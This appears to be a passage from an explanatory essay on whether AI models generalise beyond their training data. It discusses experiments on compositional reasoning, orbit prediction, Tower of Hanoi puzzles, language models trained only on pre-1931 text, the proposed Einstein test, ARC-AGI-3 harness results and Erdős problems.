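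The strongest objection to the experiment itself is that three pairs are weak evidence that the notation means "do any operation, then any other". A pupil who had seen only those three might also guess wrong about the fourth. The models learned the missing pair quickly once it made up about one in every 6,700 examples of further training, so they cannot have been far from the general rule.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) supports this objection with a different kind of model, an image generator. In its experiments, models were trained on some combinations of features, such as colour and shape, and tested on the rest. The number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. Models trained on 75% of the colour and shape combinations got both features right for every missing combination. Zhao's models had also trained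 on 75% of their combinations, but that was only three out of four, so the number of combinations probably matters as well as the share.

The form in which a fact appears can matter too. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained models similar to GPT-2 to answer questions that join two facts, like the one about where Mira's sister Ana lives, without writing out any steps. The models learned to do this for facts that had appeared in joined questions during training, but accuracy stayed near zero for facts that had appeared only on their own. When the experimenters also presented those facts in the form that the second half of a joined question requires, accuracy on the new combinations became perfect after a long delay.

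A likely explanation is the limited number of layers, which Byrnes also mentioned. The model has to identify Ana before it can look up where she lives. If it has stored her city only in an early layer, the computation has already passed that layer by then. Writing down Ana's name first lets the model start again from the first layer, so this failure matters less for systems that reason in writing.

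Training on combined tasks can also make a skill more robust. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a model learned to build search trees, a structure that programmers use to keep data in order. The tests used more lopsided trees than the training did. The trained model outperformed its base model at every degree of lopsidedness, but this doesn't show that its own accuracy held steady.

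### From orbits to forces

A system could also learn to predict something accurately without learning what produces it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions well by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to tides and falling apples.

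Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not trained on. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, giving it only some of the true forces. Finally, they fitted a formula to its predictions for the rest.

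Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Fitting a formula to the model's predictions gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. When the team replaced the transformer with a simple method that had direct access to positions, velocities and masses, the same fitting procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the procedure did not cause the transformer's wrong formulas.

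Unknown planetary masses do not seem to explain the model's failure. The orbits showed little about these masses, because a planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, and the simulation ignored the pull of planets on each other. But the team gave the model two true forces from every test orbit, which were enough to infer any constant factor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better, predicting a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

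A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict well without fully capturing what produces the data. Models trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When the team trained one of them further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the board it drew frequently matched those on the real one. Pretraining rewards a model for distinguishing two boards only if the difference affects the next move.

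The same experiments also contain evidence that what a transformer learned about the Othello board by predicting moves helped it with another task. After this pretraining, it learned to judge which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random parameters.

The strongest objection to the orbit experiment comes from *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the design made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to find. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every interval as a separate token. The model therefore began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had learned the order only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly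 learn a law that depends on distance.

They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When the model could use 100 earlier positions, it learned Kepler's solution. The team could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the model's internal activations, but the force much less precisely. When the model could use only the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

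Of the two ways to predict, fitting an ellipse gave more accurate predictions far ahead, because noise in any one position matters less when there are a hundred of them. Training therefore rewarded the model for using Kepler's approach.

The repair also has weaknesses. People who already knew Newton's law chose the limit of two positions, because the law lets one calculate a planet's next position from its last two. This calculation requires knowing the sun's mass, which never changed in Liu's simulation. Vafa's suns varied in mass, so one would need at least a third position to calculate how strongly the sun pulls. Reading the force from a model's activations is also an easier test than Vafa's, which required the model to use what it had learned for a new purpose.

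Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. Each model was given the positions of a planet orbiting a sun and ten of the 450 forces, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The predictions were mostly poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and writing out hundreds of precise numbers is difficult in itself. But it shows that a model can be trained on text containing a law and still fail to apply it when the prompt does not identify the problem.

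### Longer puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. She may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, she moves the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the seven on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

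The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at eight, which takes 255. With still more disks, accuracy fell to zero for every model. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output length limits. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not carry out exact procedures reliably and might face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

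Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He objected that very long solutions exceed what a model can output. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while the limit for some of the models was 64,000. Models also sometimes stopped early and said that the pattern continued. When he asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

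Lawsen also pointed out that errors accumulate over successive moves. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, a modest error rate is enough to produce what looks like a sudden collapse. The table is based on an accuracy of 99.73% per move.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
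| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% |

Neither objection fully explains the results. The models failed at eight or nine disks, far below the text limit, and Shojaee's team removed everything above 12 disks from a revised version of the paper without changing its conclusion. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move whatever the number of disks, but it came at around move 40 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. The team also reran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, and it still collapsed, but this doesn't rule out accumulating mistakes, because a model's most probable move can also be wrong.

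*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the text limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports a similar failure by Qwen3-4B, a small model without long written reasoning. Given seven disks, it moved correctly until move 22, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and reported at move 63 that every disk had arrived, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

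The critics were right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless her own agent is present. Shojaee's team had tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle impossible, and had counted every answer to those cases as a failure. They dropped those cases from the revision and replied that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

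Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this about a hundred times moves everybody without separating an actor from her agent. This method doesn't work with a boat for three, so the player has to search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results also suggest this, since it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web.

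That suspicion also limits what Lawsen's programs show. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this point about tools in general, comparing a model that uses them to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The comparison is fair if the aim is to measure unaided reasoning. But people also use paper for a task of a thousand steps, and a system that writes and runs a correct program has solved the longer problem.

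In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported an error-free solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly cheap model that does no long reasoning. Each request gave the model the solution method and the current position and asked for one move, and the system repeated the request until one answer was clearly ahead of the others. So the rule was easy for the model, but applying it consistently over hundreds of moves was hard. However, people had divided up the task and supplied the method, and Roitblat would count that help as part of the machine's "anthropogenic debt".

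### Procedures and combinations in larger models

Failures in controlled tests show what models cannot do with certain data. Other researchers have taken questions that a model answers correctly and asked which parts of the training data made the correct answers possible. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each question, they estimated how much each of five million training documents had affected the probability of the model's answer.

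Some questions asked for facts, such as the height of a mountain, and others for simple mathematics, such as the slope of a line through two points. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question but almost never the answer to a mathematical one, even when that answer appeared elsewhere in the sample. For mathematics, they tended to show how to solve the same type of problem, with other numbers or in computer code, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to others.

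The slope of the line through (3, 4) and (5, 10) is (10 − 4)/(5 − 3) = 3. If the model learned to calculate this from documents about other lines, it applied a procedure to a new case. However, the sample was a small part of the training data, and the method for estimating influence is approximate. The procedures were also in the training text, so the study provides little evidence on whether a model could find a procedure that was absent from it.

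New combinations are easier to produce in large numbers. In 2023 Dingli Yu and colleagues introduced Skill-Mix, a test in which a model must write a few sentences on a random topic that demonstrate several random skills. One task might call for a short text about gardening that contains a metaphor, a red herring and an example of self-serving bias. Choosing five of 101 skills and one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion possible tasks. Few of these combinations can have occurred in any training text. GPT-4 managed five skills at once fairly often, while weaker models usually struggled with three.

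Language models graded the Skill-Mix answers, with some checks by people, and graders can be more lenient about the use of a metaphor than about a sum. A piece of writing can also pass with small flaws, whereas a single wrong letter makes an answer wrong in Zhao's tests with strings of letters. Skill-Mix is still good evidence that a large model can combine skills in ways it has not seen, while Zhao's small models almost always failed on the missing pair.

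### Whether the gap closes with scale

If small models fail because they are small, their failures are weak evidence about the larger systems under debate. The results on size are mixed. Zhao's team found the same failures in models with 62,000 parameters and with 3 billion. Existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends after the team trained them on the letter strings. In Liu's experiments, widening the network barely improved the model's map of space and sometimes made it worse, while using fewer, larger intervals helped a great deal.

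But these experiments enlarged the model while its training data stayed narrow. A company that builds a larger model usually trains it on more varied text too. In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues increased both network size and the amount of training data, and found that the networks learned to handle new combinations, provided the training examples covered enough of the possible ones. This agrees with the results on image generators and would explain why Zhao's larger models did no better, since they all learned from the same three pairs.

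For language models, the effect of scale depends on the kind of novelty. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes questions that required combining two facts. Larger models answered more questions about the individual facts correctly, but when a model got both facts right, it still failed to combine them roughly 40% of the time, whatever its size. The models failed less often when they wrote out the steps, which fits the explanation about layers.

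Scale more clearly increases the length of task a model can complete. In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The task needs no planning or knowledge, so it measures only whether a model can carry out many steps in a row. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer, even when the smaller ones were already perfect at a single step. A small improvement in accuracy per step can produce a large difference in length. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 690. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Increasing their size did not fix this, but having them reason in writing did. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more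 than 1,000 steps.

The failures of small models show that a model can predict accurately without learning a general rule. A transformer, for example, can predict orbits almost perfectly and still have no usable law of force. These failures don't establish a fixed limit. Whether a larger model learns the rule depends on its data, how it represents the data, and whether the rule is the best way to predict.

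Because coverage matters, success is also harder to interpret. A model trained on more combinations is better at new ones, but fewer combinations are new to it. When a later model passes a test that an earlier one failed, it may have learned a more general skill, or its training text may have included the altered version and the paper that introduced the test. Experimenters who choose all the training data can distinguish these explanations, but so far they have done so mostly with models trained for narrow tasks, such as rearranging letters or tracking planets. For a model trained on a wide range of text, one way to be sure that some material is new is to train it only on text written before a certain date.

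## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

Text from before 1931 cannot include Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. If a model trained only on such text came up with either idea, memorization could not explain its success. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls such models vintage language models.

Researchers could instead take a modern model and disguise the discovery, but the disguise may fail for the discoveries they care about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's older theory of the aether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing science. The model was right 87% of the time. When neutral labels replaced the names, it did no better than chance overall, yet it still picked relativity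 in all 12 trials. A model can recognize relativity from the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) even when it isn't told what the letters stand for.

A date limit avoids this problem if later text stays out, which is hard to ensure. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1960, and that library catalogues sometimes give the wrong year. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a subtler leak in the data for their own model, TypewriterLM. Their largest source dated some journals by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. They traced two of the model's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes.

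### A programming language from the future

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

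Some later history leaked into the training text. An early version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation, and the final version has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The conversational version of talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 after it. By a looser standard that ignores the date, it knew 0.9% of the later events. Leaks about famous events therefore seem to be rare, but the test may miss some, since the model could recall only about a third of the events from before its cutoff.

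Levine and colleagues' main test of generalisation was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Each task describes what a function should do, and a program checks the answer on test cases. The prompt also included a few other randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The models had 100 attempts at each task and needed only one correct attempt to pass.

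The team ran the test on pairs of vintage and web-trained models of increasing size. The vintage models did far worse, as expected, since the web contains a lot of code. But they improved slowly and steadily as the computation used to train them grew about a thousandfold. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

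In the most interesting success, the model wrote a function to decode a cipher. The prompt contained the encoding function, which moves each letter five places along the alphabet. It numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5 and starts again from 0 after 25, so x (23) becomes 28, which wraps round to 2, or c. The model copied this function and changed the plus sign to a minus, so c (2) becomes −3, which wraps round to 23, or x.

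Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with a hundred attempts the model could also have succeeded by luck. A model that copied the example and happened to change the sign in one attempt out of fifty would have an 87% chance of solving the task. People before 1931 also wrote plenty about ciphers and about undoing addition by subtraction, so only the notation was new. The result is still a small piece of clean evidence that a model can make some use of a field absent from its training text.

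On standard tests, talkie does worse on average than its web-trained twin. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two models are similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. According to the notes published with talkie, their training texts also differ in subject matter, so the date cannot explain every difference. Scanning errors also affect the comparison. In the team's experiments, a model trained on old texts from ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

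### How surprising later events were

Levine and colleagues also measured how well talkie predicts descriptions of events it cannot have read about. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and divided each description's total surprisal by its length in bytes (normally one per English letter). An 80-character description with a total surprisal of 96 bits therefore scores 1.2. The average score rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

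Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on events from Wikipedia with three vintage models and a modern one, Llama 3.1. Each vintage model's scores rose around its own cutoff, while Llama 3.1's stayed almost flat. This is evidence against the explanation that later events simply have harder descriptions.

The rise in surprise confirms that the date limit mostly works, but it is a poor measure of foresight. A description of the first Moon landing contains names and phrases that hardly anyone used in 1930, so some of the surprise comes from the vocabulary. A test of foresight would have to compare surprise at true descriptions with surprise at false ones that use the same words and would have seemed equally plausible at the time.

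When someone asked talkie directly about the future, it answered that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". This was a common hope in 1930. But talkie also has some leaked information about the Second World War, so a leak can be present without showing up in a particular answer.

The Decoder also reports the model's prediction that in 2026 steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. The German liner *Bremen* had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. The prediction was out of date before the cutoff, probably because much of the training text is far older than 1930. Even though a vintage model's training text runs up to its cutoff, its output may not reflect the latest knowledge of that year, which matters a good deal if the model is meant to make the next discovery.

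### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla tried to get such a discovery from a much smaller model. In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then prompted it with descriptions of the observations that led physicists to relativity and quantum theory. Some of its answers came close, including a statement that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and a suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla saw glimpses of intuition in such answers but thought the model was too small for meaningful reasoning.

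His caution seems right, because both answers have precedents in older physics. Isaac Newton argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books often discussed his view. Physicists also knew from increasingly precise experiments that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. To match Einstein's 1905 explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model would have had to add that each quantity's energy is proportional to the light's frequency. That relation let physicists predict how fast the electrons would come out.

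Hla also knew which observations mattered. A physicist in 1900 had many puzzling results to choose from, most of which led nowhere. A prompt that presents only the decisive ones spares the model from having to pick them out. The model may also have picked up modern ideas after pretraining because, as Luo and colleagues point out, its conversational version was trained on answers that modern language models had written freely.

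Readers can also read more into an answer than it contains. Vintage models write fluently about things they have no information on. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that explained Bitcoin in terms of the rules for ritual jade in the Zhou dynasty. That answer is obviously empty, but an equally empty sentence about light might sound right to someone who has studied quantum theory.

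Luo and colleagues tested the base models on multiple-choice school science questions. Most have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
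| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions is unlikely to have reasoned its way to relativity.

Some of the gap between models trained on old text and those trained on modern text comes from the style of the questions. In another test from the same study, models had to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. After the team removed scenes that needed modern knowledge, talkie scored 15 percentage points below Qwen3-4B. When they rewrote some of the remaining scenes in 1800s prose, the gap fell to less than 2 points, mainly because Qwen3-4B did worse.

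### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. People now call this version of the experiment the Einstein test. Talkie cannot be used for this test because its training text runs fifteen years past the discovery.

A 1911 cutoff makes discovering general relativity easier than it may sound. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Both would be available to the model if its training text included German journals. The model would still have to find the right mathematics for curved space and then the field equations. Einstein had expert help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann, but they mistakenly rejected a nearly correct answer and lost about two years.

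Five researchers independently proposed a fuller procedure in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. The builders submit their system's design and training procedure before a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough. The committee supplies the knowledge that existed before the breakthrough and carefully worded guidance about the problems scientists faced at the time. The system may request experiments, and a team of assistants gives it the results of any that were possible then. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

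This procedure prevents builders from preparing for a known answer, and it allows for the many discoveries that needed new observations. But the experts who write the guidance still know the answer and, as noted in the proposal, could give it away by mentioning a detail that seems important only in hindsight. The proposal also doesn't specify how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce, so a single lucky guess might count for too much.

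Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail for a deeper reason. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he points out that Einstein had almost no data that contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifted by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted. Astronomers had tried to explain it with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been much simpler than rethinking space and time.

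Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He thinks it could not have arrived at those assumptions, because Einstein found them by imagining physical situations, such as what a person in free fall would feel. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains his distinction between two kinds of guess. A doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease chooses among existing explanations, which language models can also do, but Einstein had to invent one that nobody had yet put into words.

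This is a good reason to doubt that prediction alone would lead a model to relativity. But a system can also look for contradictions between theories. Zahavy thinks a modern system could plausibly notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Reinforcement learning could reward it for resolving such conflicts even when the data show no error. Hassabis's version of the test avoids much of the objection, because Einstein's thought about free fall dates from 1907 and the model could have read about it.

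Another objection is that the test is too hard. According to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article about the proposal, Elon Musk argued that Einstein was so exceptional that a machine matching him would be a superintelligence, well beyond AGI. AGI does have to cover the range of human abilities, which includes Einstein's. But if general intelligence required matching the best person who ever lived at every task, no human would have it. Nearly all physicists in 1911 failed to discover general relativity, but that doesn't mean they lacked general intelligence.

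A system could also fail the test with a sensible answer. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity and simpler than Einstein's. It predicted Mercury's orbit incorrectly, as Newton's theory did, but Einstein took it seriously. A model that produced Nordström's theory from text available in 1911 would have failed the test, even though it had gone well beyond that text.

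Passing the test would therefore be strong evidence that a system trained on human writing can make discoveries that aren't in that writing, especially if it made several, but a failure would be only weak evidence that the system wasn't general.

### Too little old text

The existing vintage models are also too small for a fair test. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, needed about 2 × 10²² operations. This is roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Inkling, a 2026 model from the start-up Thinking Machines, uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. By the same formula, Inkling's training took more than 500 times as much computation as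 talkie's.

Money alone cannot close this gap, because nobody can write more text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as useful as training on fresh text. But four passes over a trillion tokens would still be less than a tenth of Inkling's training data. An earlier cutoff leaves much less text, and Luo and colleagues had only 54 billion tokens from before 1914.

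Text in other languages will add some training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, uses 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie. On questions of historical knowledge, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6, compared with 94.4 for Kimi K3, a large modern model. We can't tell from a model that lacks most of what an educated person knew in 1930 whether a model with all of that knowledge could go further.

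A small vintage model's success is more informative than its failure. If talkie can adapt a Python function without having read any code, training on text is enough to produce that ability, and a larger model trained the same way can probably do it too. But a larger model may also succeed where a small one fails. GPT-2 had trouble with examples in a prompt, and GPT-3 showed that this wasn't a limit of the method. The steady improvement on the Python test gives some reason to expect more from larger vintage models, but writing simple one-line programs is too different from deriving general relativity for the trend to predict much.

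Researchers could get more text by choosing a later date. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions a series of small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, which other researchers built so that a model used for forecasting could not have read about the events it was forecasting. A model with a 2011 cutoff could train on a large part of the web and would not know about CRISPR gene editing, which biologists introduced in 2012. But web pages change after publication, so it would be harder to keep later information out of the training text, and there would be fewer later discoveries to test the model on.

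*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding the shortage in another way, by putting a system in an artificial world with hidden laws and testing whether it can invent a simple theory of them. A full-sized modern model could take this test, because no book describes the laws of a newly invented world. The designer would have to avoid laws that resemble those in physics textbooks, or the model might recognise them as easily as it recognised relativity. The other way to test a full-sized model on something it cannot have read is to give it a real problem that nobody has solved.

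## Results on problems that nobody had solved or seen

Newly invented games and unsolved problems are useful for testing AI systems because nobody can have written down how to win or solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tests systems on such games, and others have tested them on open problems in mathematics. By late 2026 the leading systems had impressive results on both, though the evidence is much better for some results than for others.

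### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells her the rules or the goal. She might press a key, see a blue block slide until it hits a wall, notice that a bar at the edge has shrunk, and guess that she has a limited number of moves to get the block somewhere. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

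The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, it is roughly

(a good human player's actions ÷ the AI's actions)²

If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and an AI that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. An AI that matched the person on level 1, took twice as many actions on level 2 and got no further would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10%.

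When the Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Squaring makes low scores look even lower, but a system that finished every level with five times as many actions as a person would still have scored 4%, so Opus had made very little progress. People can solve all the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, though a typical person might well fail some of them.

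About six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to its task. A model only turns an input into an output, so a harness has to give it the grid, pass its chosen action to the game, and determine how much of the earlier play the next request includes.

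The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
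| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also warns that people often compare Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The warning is right, but the title overstates the harness's role, because preserving a model's memory doesn't tell it the rules of a game. The people who set the human standard also remembered what they had just done, so 99.9% is arguably the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, while 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

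Other harnesses do contain help from people. Before the release, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game, which the harness did not suit.

A company can also train a model on a huge number of similar puzzles. The Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Each number in those puzzles stands for a colour. When Google's Gemini 3 attempted them, it correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The Foundation deliberately made the private games in *ARC-AGI-3* different from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's training included similar games.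 If it did, Astra still had to discover the rules of each game, which would be generalisation to new rules within a familiar kind of task.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the well over a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems listed there as open, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

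Later claims were more substantial. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra. But Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each success without saying how many other problems it had paid to attempt and failed to solve. Experts also told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

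Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that avoids most of these doubts. Bloom selected 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

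Requiring proofs in Lean may hide some of a model's ability. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had translated into Lean. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished writing the argument in Lean.

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three further problems.

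| Problem | What Astra proved | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct sums can have smaller members than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A kind of infinite network that Erdős expected to exist does not | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a large set have many different prime factors | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
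| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Link limits for networks can grow at every rate in a certain range | 1 of 3 | $617 |

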